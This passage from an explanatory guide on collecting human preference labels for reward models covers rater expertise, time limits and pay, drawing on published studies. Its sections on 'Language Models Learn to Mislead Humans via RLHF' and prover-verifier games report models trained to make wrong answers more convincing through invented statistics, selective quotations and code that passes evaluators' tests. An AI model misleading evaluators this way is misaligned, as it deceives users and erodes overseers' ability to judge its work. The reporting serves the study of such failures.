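The effect of length may also change direction. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals whether a model's answers to critical-thinking questions were correct. Participants judged wrong answers to be correct about 75% of the time when the answers were short, 46% when they were medium-length and 69% when they were long. Length made little difference for correct answers. The study had only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, and each question came with an answer of only one length, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the questions were.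 Anyone who expects length to matter should write each test answer at three lengths, because comparing only the shortest and longest could miss a dip in the middle.

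## Choosing raters: crowdworkers, trained generalists and specialists

Studies of raters use the word "expert" for several abilities. A historian of the War of 1812 knows the subject and may spot the wrong date in the long New Orleans answer without looking it up. A generalist trained in the rating task may not know when the negotiators signed the treaty, but has learned to check dates before comparing styles. Someone with a master's degree in literature has neither advantage, but may read more carefully after years of study.

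Subject knowledge reduces how much raters need to check, while training helps them decide what to check and how to apply the guidelines. General education may help a little with both. Most research compares "experts" with crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks through online marketplaces, without establishing which of these made the difference.

### Graduates and crowdworkers on planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, took 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 answer each in 12 ways, six about 100 words long and six about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had several minor errors and one had several major errors. The other two had no planted factual errors but contained spelling or grammar mistakes typical of someone learning English. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong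 numbers. Major errors were false statements or bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

Each version was paired with every other version twice, once on each side of the screen, which made 5,280 comparisons. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowdworkers in the United States judged all of them. These workers had strong records on the site, and the interface made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. A second group of 20 people, who qualified by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the comparisons under the same instructions. Wu and Aji call this group experts, but they were not subject specialists, and Wu and Aji had deliberately left out questions that needed specialist knowledge.

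The results are Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. Every version starts at 1,000 and gains or loses points as it wins or loses comparisons. A lead of 100 points implies a 64% chance of winning.

| Answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Graduates' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 |

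The crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, and the graduates did the reverse. The ratings imply that a crowdworker would choose the short correct answer 42% of the time and a graduate 69%.

With length as the surface cue, these four rows give a conflict pair and an aligned pair. Elo ratings use the same curve as the Bradley-Terry formula, so they convert directly into the two weights from the previous section. For the crowdworkers, c is 0.28 and s is 0.60, and for the graduates, c is 1.34 and s is 0.56. Correctness (c) counted nearly five times as much with the graduates, while length (s) counted about the same. The graduates chose better because errors put them off more, and there is little sign that length attracted them less.

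This calculation has weaknesses. A correct answer of 100 words usually contains more useful information than one of 50, so part of s reflects a reasonable preference. The graduates' ratings also rest on only about 33 comparisons per version, against 880 for the crowdworkers. And Wu and Aji looked at how often each group chose the longer answer and found the weakest length bias among the graduates. But the graduates declared more ties, which would lower that count. Averaged over all six kinds of answer, the graduates rated the long version 154 points above the short one, compared with 93 points for the crowdworkers.

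Neither group penalized small errors much. The ratings imply that graduates would prefer a long correct answer to a long answer with one minor error 54% of the time, and crowdworkers 52% of the time. The wrong date in the New Orleans answer is an error of this size, though it decides the question. Either both groups missed such errors or they thought them unimportant.

Cohen's kappa between the crowdworkers and the graduates was 0.08, barely better than chance. It was calculated from one crowdworker's choice and one graduate's choice on each item, so it reflects individual raters' inconsistency as well as any difference between the groups. Wu and Aji don't report kappa within each group, which would separate the two sources of disagreement.

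It is also unclear whether education produced the graduates' advantage, since doubting the advice about coffee doesn't require a master's degree. The graduates took about two minutes over each comparison and cost more to employ, so they may have read more carefully.

### Professional translators with and without a new format

Projects that hire experts often also give them a more demanding task, so the results don't show which change made the difference. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) separated the two. The Google team collected ratings of English-to-German and Chinese-to-English news translations, with ten versions of each text, some by machines and some by people. Crowdworkers rated each segment, usually a sentence, from 0 to 6 for meaning and grammar. Six professional translators used the same scale. Six other professionals marked individual errors,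 and a formula converted these into points, generally five for a major error and one for a minor one.

| English to German | Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

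Replacing crowdworkers with professionals on the same scale widened the gap between the best human and the best machine translation from 0.20 to 1.21 points. When professionals marked errors instead of using the scale, the order of the translations stayed almost the same. For the Chinese texts, crowdworkers ranked a machine first and the two human translations second and seventh, while professionals ranked both human translations highest with either method. The choice of raters therefore mattered more than the choice of format for ranking whole systems.

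The format made more difference on single segments, where the professionals' ratings under the two methods had a rank correlation of only about 0.5. This matters for preference labels because a reward model learns from individual labels, not system averages.

The ratings of the paraphrased translation exposed a surface cue other than polish, namely literalness. Linguists had reworded an existing human translation as heavily as they could. Professionals ranked the result above every machine translation, but crowdworkers ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues take this as support for the view that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate. A rater can match a literal translation to the source almost word by word, while a freer one takes more thought to check.

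The professional and crowd ratings differed in more than the raters' expertise. Each segment received three ratings from professionals and one from the crowd, though averaging over more than 1,400 segments should already smooth out most random error. The difference in practice is more serious, because a professional on the German task rated about 7,000 segments, while a crowdworker rated about 50 on average. By the end, the professionals had far more experience with the rating scale as well as with translation.

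### Summaries and supportive messages

In SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, five crowdworkers and three people with a background in summarization research rated every summary under the same instructions. They scored coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. Raters can check factual consistency against the article without outside knowledge, so comparing the two groups on it tests care and skill at rating more than subject knowledge.

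Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these ratings in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. Alpha between the crowd's median rating and the experts' was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for factual consistency and −0.39 for fluency.

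Alpha falls when two groups use different parts of the scale, so the negative figures do not mean that crowdworkers preferred the false summaries. The experts gave about 90% of the summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, while the crowd spread its ratings more evenly. A language model in the same study had an alpha of −0.38 with the experts on fluency, although it ranked the summaries in a somewhat similar order. The crowd's ranking may also have been closer to the experts' than its alpha indicates. Even so, the crowd's unadjusted consistency ratings would have been a poor guide to what the experts thought was true.

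The crowdworkers' four ratings also tended to rise and fall together. The average alpha between pairs of criteria was 0.45 for the crowdworkers and 0.05 for the experts. Haldar and colleagues conclude that the crowdworkers came close to giving one overall score four times, consistent with a halo effect.

After one round of rating, the crowdworkers agreed more than the experts did (alpha of 0.49 versus 0.41), so a project that chose raters by first-round agreement would have chosen the crowdworkers. The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round in which they corrected their ratings. The crowdworkers had no second round, so part of the experts' higher final agreement may come from reviewing their work rather than from expertise.

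For supportive messages, it is harder to say whose judgment should count as correct. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts and a varying number of crowdworkers answered 21 questions about the replies, such as whether they validated the person's emotions. Agreement between experts was moderate, with a median weighted kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions, perhaps because they gave the writers credit for meaning well.

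Kumar and colleagues conclude that training does not close this gap, based on a set of conversations that crowdworkers rated after an hour of training. The trained workers had a kappa of 0.51 with the experts on whether the reply explored the person's feelings, while pairs of experts had kappas between 0.74 and 0.84. But the trained workers reached 0.70 on whether the reply expressed warmth, higher than any pair of experts. Their kappa with the experts averaged 0.53 over the three questions in that set, compared with 0.23 to 0.35 for the crowdworkers in the other three sets. The conversations and questions also differed between sets, so this doesn't prove that training worked, but it makes the evidence against training look weaker than the conclusion suggests.

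In some of the conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of nine questions, the crowdworkers' ratings matched theirs more closely than the experts' ratings did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The researchers caution that the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may have agreed only because both rated generously. Still, a project that wants to know how a message will make ordinary users feel may do better to ask ordinary users, though their preferences can't settle factual questions such as the date of a treaty.

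### What else changes with the raters

All of these comparisons changed other conditions along with expertise.

| Comparison | What "expert" meant | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji | A master's degree | Higher cost, and possibly more time per item |
| Freitag and colleagues | Professional translation work | Far more practice, and three ratings per segment instead of one |
| SummEval, reanalysed by Haldar and colleagues | A background in summarization research | A second round to correct ratings |
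| Kumar and colleagues | Expertise in communication | Possibly effort, and more conversations per rater |

Motivation probably differed in all four as well. A specialist recruited by name has a reputation to protect, while a crowdworker on a marketplace is usually anonymous. In the earlier inequality, the specialist may have both a shorter check and a larger B, the value of getting the label right. If so, a project could get some of the same improvement from its existing raters by paying them differently or giving them more time.

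A project cannot randomly assign expertise, but it can test the same raters on more than one subject. Suppose it hires historians and chemists on identical terms and gives both groups conflict pairs in both subjects. On the history pairs, the historians are right 85% of the time and the chemists 62%. On the chemistry pairs, the chemists are right 82% of the time and the historians 65%. Specialists therefore beat outsiders by 23 points in history and 17 in chemistry, an average of 20. Differences between the groups in general education, care or pay cannot explain that average, because each group is specialist in one subject and outsider in the other.

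None of the four comparisons had this design. Specialists probably lose much of their advantage outside their own field, but these studies did not measure how much. Buyers of "expert labels" should therefore ask vendors which subjects each rater covered, not only how many raters have degrees.

### Qualified raters who disagree or reward style

In ordinary preference work, experts often disagree. MultiPref is a public set of 10,461 answer pairs, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as having a graduate degree in the relevant domain. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the pairs, counting ties as a separate label.

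Jha then looked only at the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha treats the 9.2% as a minimum, because pairs that each group agrees on are probably easier. In another dataset, MT-Bench, the people who built the benchmark and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable pairs. Two well-qualified groups can evidently contradict each other about as often as experts and crowdworkers do, although the datasets cover different tasks. This analysis had no independently established correct answers, so it cannot show which group was more accurate.

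Much of this disagreement may concern taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) read samples of MultiPref pairs on which raters had disagreed, and assigned each pair one or more likely reasons for the disagreement. Length was a reason in 38% of cases, formatting in 20%, and errors in only 14%. In HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset from the makers of HelpSteer3-Preference, the figures were 44%, 32% and 24%. The researchers inferred these reasons themselves and did not separate experts from crowdworkers. But if one rater wants a full explanation and another wants two sentences, choosing raters with graduate degrees will not resolve the disagreement. The finding also shows that a general preference for length can hide large differences between individuals.

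HelpSteer3-Preference offers a rough test of whether formal qualifications reduce the weight raters give to style. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for raters of scientific and technical answers, and work experience in software engineering for raters of code. Raters of general questions had less stringent requirements. The same vendor managed all three groups. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each group's labels and tested it on RM-Bench, the benchmark with small planted errors. The formulas from the previous section give each model's weights for correctness and style.

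| Labels used for training | Correct when style favours the right answer | Correct when style favours the wrong answer | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 90.4% | 67.5% | 1.49 | 0.76 |
| Science and engineering, degree required | 90.6% | 70.1% | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| Code, work experience required | 94.0% | 52.2% | 1.42 | 1.33 |

The science labels produced almost the same weights as the general ones. The software engineers' labels produced a much larger surface weight, so the reward model trained on them did little better than chance when the wrong answer looked better. The engineers were partly following instructions. Besides the usual qualities, their guidelines asked them to consider comments and coding style, which working programmers have good reasons to value. But RM-Bench also covers conversation, mathematics and safety, and the reward model seems to have favored presentation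 in those subjects too, although nobody had asked for it there.

The three sets of labels differ in size and in the prompts they cover, so the table cannot isolate the effect of qualifications. But it does show that requiring them does not guarantee a low surface weight. The practising lawyers also shifted towards weaker legal work once it was longer. Agreement scores did not reveal the problem in HelpSteer3-Preference, where the weighted kappa after filtering was between 0.89 and 0.90 for all three groups.

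### Assigning items to raters

Hiring specialists helps only if they receive items that match their expertise. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported a change in how contractors assigned work on Google's Gemini models. Raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic were previously instructed to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise" in a subject such as coding or mathematics, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), which relayed the report. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the example of a doctor facing a question about law.

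The new instructions told raters to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the knowledge. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reported a concern that Gemini could become more likely to give inaccurate information on sensitive subjects such as healthcare.

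Google replied that raters review content and also give "valuable feedback on style, format, and other factors". Its spokesperson, Shira McNamara, said the ratings do not directly affect Google's algorithms but in aggregate help the company measure how well its systems work.

The reply is reasonable for judging style. A doctor can tell whether a legal answer is readable, and a project may want to know that. But if the doctor has to give a holistic preference, they are likely to understand only the answer's length, layout and tone, and the label will not show that the doctor did not judge the legal content. The note solves this only if the project stores it with the label and uses it. The news reports do not say what happened to the notes, or whether the ratings were used to train a reward model.

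Suppose that 30% of prompts fall outside their raters' knowledge. On conflict pairs, raters choose the correct answer 80% of the time within their knowledge and 45% outside it. If raters can't skip items, overall accuracy on conflict pairs is 69.5%. If they can, and the project sends skipped items to raters who know the subject, accuracy rises to 80%. If the project instead keeps all the labels but separates those with notes, it has reliable labels for 70% of the items and can use the rest only as evidence about style.

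A skip rule relies on raters to recognize when they don't know enough to judge an item. The New Orleans question looks like general knowledge, so few raters would skip it. Some may also avoid skipping because they aren't paid for skipped items. A project can instead test each rater in each subject. It might mix 20 conflict pairs on medicine into a rater's first weeks and require at least 15 correct choices before sending more medical items. A rater who is 80% accurate on such pairs will pass about 80% of the time, compared with about 13% for one who is 60% accurate and 2% for one who guesses. The test also needs aligned pairs, because otherwise a rater who always chose the plainer answer would get a perfect score.

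Testing every rater in every subject would take many gold items, so a project would probably start with the subjects where errors do the most harm and are hardest to see. It could also reserve its specialists for items that generalists find difficult, depending partly on its budget. A rater who fails the medical test can still judge which medical answer is easier to read, if the project records readability separately.

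## Setting the time allowed for each item

Even a rater who knows the subject may need several minutes to confirm a date or test a program, so project managers should estimate how long a check takes before setting a time limit.

### Working out a time budget

In a factuality study described later, raters working without aids checked 25.2 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. At that rate, checking a 25-sentence answer takes about an hour, and checking a pair of them takes about two.

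The table shows how far a rater would get in less time, assuming that one of the 25 sentences is false and that the rater checks them in random order.

| Time for one answer | Sentences checked | Chance of reaching the false one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.4 | 2% |
| 3 minutes | 1.3 | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 2.1 | 8% |
| 15 minutes | 6.3 | 25% |
| 60 minutes | 25 | 100% |

Raters can improve on these odds by first checking sentences that look doubtful, although a confident falsehood may not look doubtful. They can also start where the two answers disagree. The New Orleans answers disagree about when the negotiators signed the treaty, and three minutes is enough to read both answers and look up the date. Raters still need to check claims that appear in only one answer.

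The average checking time is a poor basis for a limit, because some items take far longer than others. Suppose ten items take 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 20 minutes to check, an average of 6.7. A limit of 6.7 minutes cuts off three of them, and on those three the rater is most likely to judge by appearance. A 12-minute limit cuts off only one. If raters move on as soon as they finish, the longer limit raises the average time used from 4.7 minutes to 5.9. A project can collect figures like these by running a pilot with no limit and recording how long raters take to reach the correct answer on gold items.

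### Limits that raters report

In 2023, Google contractors who compared pairs of chatbot answers had between 60 seconds and several minutes for each task, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which summarised Insider's reporting. Some said they guessed because they had no time to research which answer was better. Bloomberg obtained documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, and OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* quotes its report.

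Google may not have expected a full check in that time. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which covers the same Bloomberg report, quotes guidelines that let raters grade some answers from what they already knew or a quick web search, and that included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Yet in one training example, raters were asked to judge the accuracy of dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

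A tech workers' union and an advocacy group, AWU-CWA and TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of these workers, 69% had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of that group felt the times were often too short for accurate work. One worker described checking facts all day with five minutes for each task, enough for about two sentences at the rate above. Another had to read and grade essay-length texts in tasks with an average estimated time of five minutes.

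A time estimate can work as a limit even when the task stays open. A worker at the vendor Telus said that someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task gets paid for five. Short estimates can also change which items receive labels, since more than 60% of surveyed workers at least occasionally skipped tasks because the time was too short. They probably skip the items that take longest to check. The survey recruited through social media and worker networks, so it may overrepresent dissatisfied workers, and it covered many kinds of data work besides preference labeling.

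### Skimming compared with reading in full

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers from a single pool answer questions with and without a time limit while building *QuALITY*, a reading test for language models. The test has four-option questions about passages averaging about 3,900 words. In the timed task, workers read the question and options first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and five more to answer. They were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In the untimed task, workers read a whole passage and answered 20 questions about it. Their answers matched the final label 91.2% of the time.

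Factors other than time explain part of this gap. The final labels came largely from the untimed workers' votes, and Pang and colleagues replaced the work of those who were often wrong. They also paid question writers a bonus for questions that most timed workers missed, so the questions were unusually hard to answer by skimming. Untimed workers also earned a larger bonus for a correct answer, 50 cents compared with 20 cents in the timed task. Still, new untimed readers, whose votes did not count towards the labels, reached 93.5% by majority vote on a sample of 367 questions. Such a large gap would be hard to explain without the time limit.

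How much the time limit hurt accuracy depended on the item. On test questions that a keyword search could answer, timed workers were right 83.8% of the time. They also improved with practice, from 39.5% on the main questions in the first round to 58.4% in the last. A project that compares two limits should therefore run them side by side with equally experienced raters. Otherwise, the effect of practice may look like an effect of the limit.

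The untimed task took 50 to 60 minutes. At 250 words a minute, reading the passage takes about 15 of those minutes, which leaves about two minutes for each question. If each question came with a new passage, a worker would need about 17 minutes to answer it with the same care. Projects can save a lot of time by giving one rater all the items that depend on the same source.

### More convincing errors under the same limit

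*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training a model on human feedback makes its wrong answers harder to catch. It compares judgments of the model's output before and after training, using questions from QuALITY with a three-minute limit, which is too short to read an average passage once.

Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the passage questions. Each saw a question with two options and the model's argument for one of them, and decided which option was correct. A correct judgment earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. For the programming problems, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Their pay ranged from $1 for a fully confident mistake to $9 for a fully confident correct judgment.

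The table shows the share of all judgments that were wrong and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct (the false-positive rate). Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Wrong judgments before | Wrong judgments after | False positives before | False positives after |
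|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model based on ratings of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model based on Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the evaluators' approval of the output by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points respectively, but barely improved its correctness. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance.

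The evaluators were still trying after the models were trained. On passages, they used the full three minutes before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained models made wrong answers more convincing. On passages, the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently and supported its choice with invented statistics or selective quotations. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones could still pass every test the evaluators wrote. Some of these evaluators were misled because their tests were too narrow, not just because the programs looked right.

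The experiment compares models under a fixed three-minute limit, so it cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. Evaluators who used all three minutes might have done better with ten. The reward model in the first row was trained on ratings from people who had no time limit, so labels made without time pressure did not stop the language model from learning to mislead. Those labels may have contained the same biases, or the reward model may have generalized incorrectly from accurate ones. Wen and colleagues used small models with about seven billion parameters, and their evaluators judged single outputs instead of choosing between two.

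### Answers that take longer to check

A model's writing style can change how much a rater can check within a fixed time limit. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave contractors 45 seconds to judge a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem. When the researchers trained a model only to reach correct final answers, it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them.

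Kirchner and colleagues then tried a different method. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions were correct, and trained the larger model to write solutions that the verifier would score highly. The larger model was rewarded for correct solutions in a "helpful" role and for wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. The wrong solutions gave the verifier harder examples to learn from. Over several rounds of this training, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky ones, although that result comes from a pilot whose design Kirchner and colleagues describe as flawed.

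By the end of training, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were correct. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. The limit was always 45 seconds, so these results reflect the writing rather than the time allowed. A project that switches to a new model should time its raters again on that model's answers, because the old limit may be too short.

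### Experiments that vary the time

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters different time limits and measured the effect on preference labels. The closest evidence comes from psychology experiments on news headlines. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, had people judge headlines under a short deadline while holding a pattern in memory, then judge them again with no deadline. With time to think, people believed fewer false headlines, but their belief in true ones hardly changed.

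Sultan and colleagues (2022) compared judgments of headlines with and without time pressure in *Time Pressure Reduces Misinformation Discrimination Ability But Does Not Alter Response Bias*. Pressure made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but no more inclined overall to call headlines true. Familiarity with a headline influenced judgments under pressure too.

If raters react similarly, a short limit would weaken the effect of correctness, c, and leave the surface weight, s, roughly unchanged. If a shorter limit cut c in the earlier pilot from 1.38 to 0.80 and left s at 1.06, accuracy would fall from 92% to 87% on aligned pairs and from 58% to 44% on conflict pairs. Raters would then choose the wrong answer more than half the time when it looked better, even though polish had no more influence than before. This is only a guess about raters, since people in the headline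 experiments judged one short statement at a time and could not look anything up.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) also found that people judged relevance, trustworthiness and stance better when they had sufficient time. But even with sufficient time and no language model, they averaged only 44.3% for trustworthiness.

A project could fill the gap with a randomized pilot that compares limits of one, three and ten minutes with no limit. The project should pay by the hour and fix the number of items, so that raters lose nothing by using the extra time. It should also record how much time they use, because if raters with a ten-minute limit finish in two minutes, the pilot would provide little evidence of what eight more minutes of checking would achieve.

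### Why time spent is a poor sign of care

Raters can work slowly for reasons other than care. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, studied how raters read by blurring prompts and answers so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. They recruited 300 crowdworkers and had three of them judge each of 1,000 pairs.

Raters who disagreed read more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315, or about six seconds more over two answers of average length. They were also more likely to go back and forth between the answers. The most likely explanation is that difficult or evenly matched pairs slow raters down and also make them disagree. If a project paid extra for slow work or discarded quick labels, it might favour labels from the pairs its raters found hardest to judge.

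Re-reading was associated with higher agreement, but it does not mean that raters checked the facts. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25.4%. The pairs had no independently established correct answers, so the study cannot show which reading habits made raters more accurate.

Raters also tended to skip the ends of answers, especially those they rejected. Even raters who spend a normal amount of time on an item may therefore miss errors near the end. A project can test for this by varying where it plants errors in its gold items. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of answers. This would encourage raters to read to the end, but not to check what they read.

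Response times might instead indicate how strongly a rater prefers one answer, since people often choose faster when the choice is easy. *ResponseRank* tested this on MultiPref by ranking each rater's choices by speed, so that slow raters did not distort the results. Using these rankings to train a reward model did not help, possibly because MultiPref's raters also had to record reasons and other judgments, which added to the time.

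Very short times are more informative than long ones. Reading a pair of answers totalling 300 words takes over a minute at 250 words a minute, so a rater who regularly decides in five seconds cannot have read both. Long times can mean the rater was searching, hesitating or taking a break. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues used all the time they had and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers to questions about passages.

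### Listening instead of reading

Skimming is harder when a rater has to listen to an answer. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) randomly assigned people to read or hear the same answers and rate them from 1 to 100. Listeners had to play each recording to the end before they could skip around or replay it. They took 136 seconds on each pair of answers, compared with 79 for readers.

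Listeners and readers both rated longer answers higher, but length had less effect on listeners. The same increase in length added 3.5 points to a listener's rating and 4.9 to a reader's. The evidence for a difference is fairly weak, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 3.02 points. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners cannot skim an answer or see its length at a glance. Listeners may also find a long answer tedious to sit through.

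The extra time came with a switch from text to audio, so the experiment cannot show that time reduced the effect of length. It also did not record which answers were correct, and some of the longer ones may have deserved their higher ratings. Listening also changed which answers people preferred. The two groups favoured the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts, so a team that wants to improve written answers should be wary of collecting its labels through audio. It could instead test a text interface that reveals each answer one paragraph at a time.

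### Minimum delays and long sessions

Some interfaces make raters wait before they can submit a choice. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers had to wait 20 seconds. But reading a pair of the study's longer answers takes about 48 seconds at 250 words a minute, so a worker could submit a choice after the delay without having finished either answer. The study had no comparison group without a delay, so we can't tell whether the delay helped.

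A longer delay can reduce the earnings a rater gives up by checking, because skimming no longer saves as much time. In the starting case from the earlier section on incentives, skimming took two minutes and checking ten, which put the threshold for checking at $13.33. If the project imposes a five-minute minimum and raises its payment so that raters still earn 50 cents a minute, checking takes only five minutes more than skimming, and the threshold falls to $8.33. The benefit disappears if raters can do paid work in another browser tab while they wait.

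Long sessions raise the opposite worry, that raters start carefully and then tire. Broukhim and colleagues found that average ratings stayed stable over 20 pairs while raters got faster, and concluded that sessions of up to an hour are viable. But average ratings could stay the same even if raters had stopped checking facts. Overall accuracy can hide the change too, as in this invented example:

| Part of session | Aligned pairs correct | Conflict pairs correct | All pairs correct | s |
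|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 88% | 70% | 79% | 0.57 |
| Last quarter | 95% | 63% | 79% | 1.21 |

Accuracy is 79% in both quarters, but the surface weight has more than doubled. To detect this, a project needs enough aligned and conflict pairs at both the start and end of the session. It also needs to randomise the order of pairs for each rater so that later pairs are no harder than earlier ones. If the surface weight rises towards the end, shorter sessions may help more than a longer time limit on each item.

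## Setting pay: by item, by hour or by accuracy

A generous time limit does little good if raters lose money by using it. Most projects pay by the item or by the hour, and some add a bonus for correct answers on gold items or for agreeing with other raters. Each scheme causes different problems, which leave different signs in the data.

| Scheme | What earns the rater more | How it fails | What an auditor might see |
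|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | Finishing more items | Checking costs the rater income | Short times and low accuracy on conflict pairs |
| Hourly pay | Working more hours | Nothing rewards a correct label | Long times with no gain in accuracy |
| Bonus on gold items | Being right on those items | Raters recognise them, or a shortcut works on them | High gold scores, but many errors in a later audit of ordinary items |
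| Bonus for agreement | Matching other raters | Raters guess what others will choose | Rising agreement with flat or falling accuracy on conflict pairs |

### How a quota turns hourly pay into a piece rate

Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist who rates chatbot answers on the platform Outlier, told Nieman Lab that most of her projects paid $17 to $20 an hour. A rater paid by the hour loses nothing by looking up a date, unless the project also expects a certain number of items an hour.

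Suppose a project pays $30 an hour, the same 50 cents a minute as in the earlier examples, and a rater takes two minutes to judge an item by its look or ten minutes to judge it with a check. If the quota is 30 items an hour, a rater who skims every item needs the whole hour to meet it, and a single check leaves the rater four items short. If the project cuts pay in proportion to the shortfall, the check costs the rater $4, as it would under a piece rate of $1 an item. A quota of 12 items leaves 36 spare minutes, which is enough for four checks but not a fifth.

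Paying for estimated time, as the Telus worker described, has the same effect. In Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023), Ed Stackhouse, a former rater of Google's chatbot Bard, gives the example of a two-minute task that takes 15 minutes to verify. A rater who took all 15 minutes but was paid for two would earn 13% of the advertised wage.

An auditor can look for hourly output that clusters just above the quota, and for accuracy on conflict pairs that drops when a rater has fallen behind. Without a quota, the hours raters log may be a poor measure of how much they worked. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk said they often did something else until a task's minimum response time had passed.

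### What higher pay buys

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts offered crowdworkers different rates for tasks such as ordering images and finding words among jumbled letters. Higher pay led people to complete more tasks, but not to do them better. Mason and Watts suggested that better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, and so felt no more motivated than the others. But paying only for a completed set of work produced better results for less money than paying for each piece. A rating project could similarly pay for an item only once the rater has given a source for each disputed claim.

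Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay could improve quality. They paid 1,000 crowdworkers a base of 50 cents to proofread articles containing 20 deliberately inserted spelling errors. Workers who learned after accepting the task that they would also receive an unconditional $1 bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than workers with no bonus.

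Ho and colleagues attribute this to fear of rejection. On Mechanical Turk, a client can reject poor work and pay nothing, and the rejection also damages the worker's record. Workers have more to lose when a task pays more. Consistent with this explanation, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors when the instructions guaranteed payment for finding just one. Secure pay therefore removes one reason to be careful, and a project that switches from piece rates to hourly wages may need to give raters another.

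Very high pay can encourage raters to rush. Huang and colleagues analysed survey responses from 148 crowdworkers, one of whom said that when pay is extremely high, people hurry to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them all. This is one person's account, and the problem it describes comes from sharing a limited batch of work. Reserving a fixed number of items for each rater would remove the competition for tasks without lowering pay.

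### When a bonus for accuracy helps

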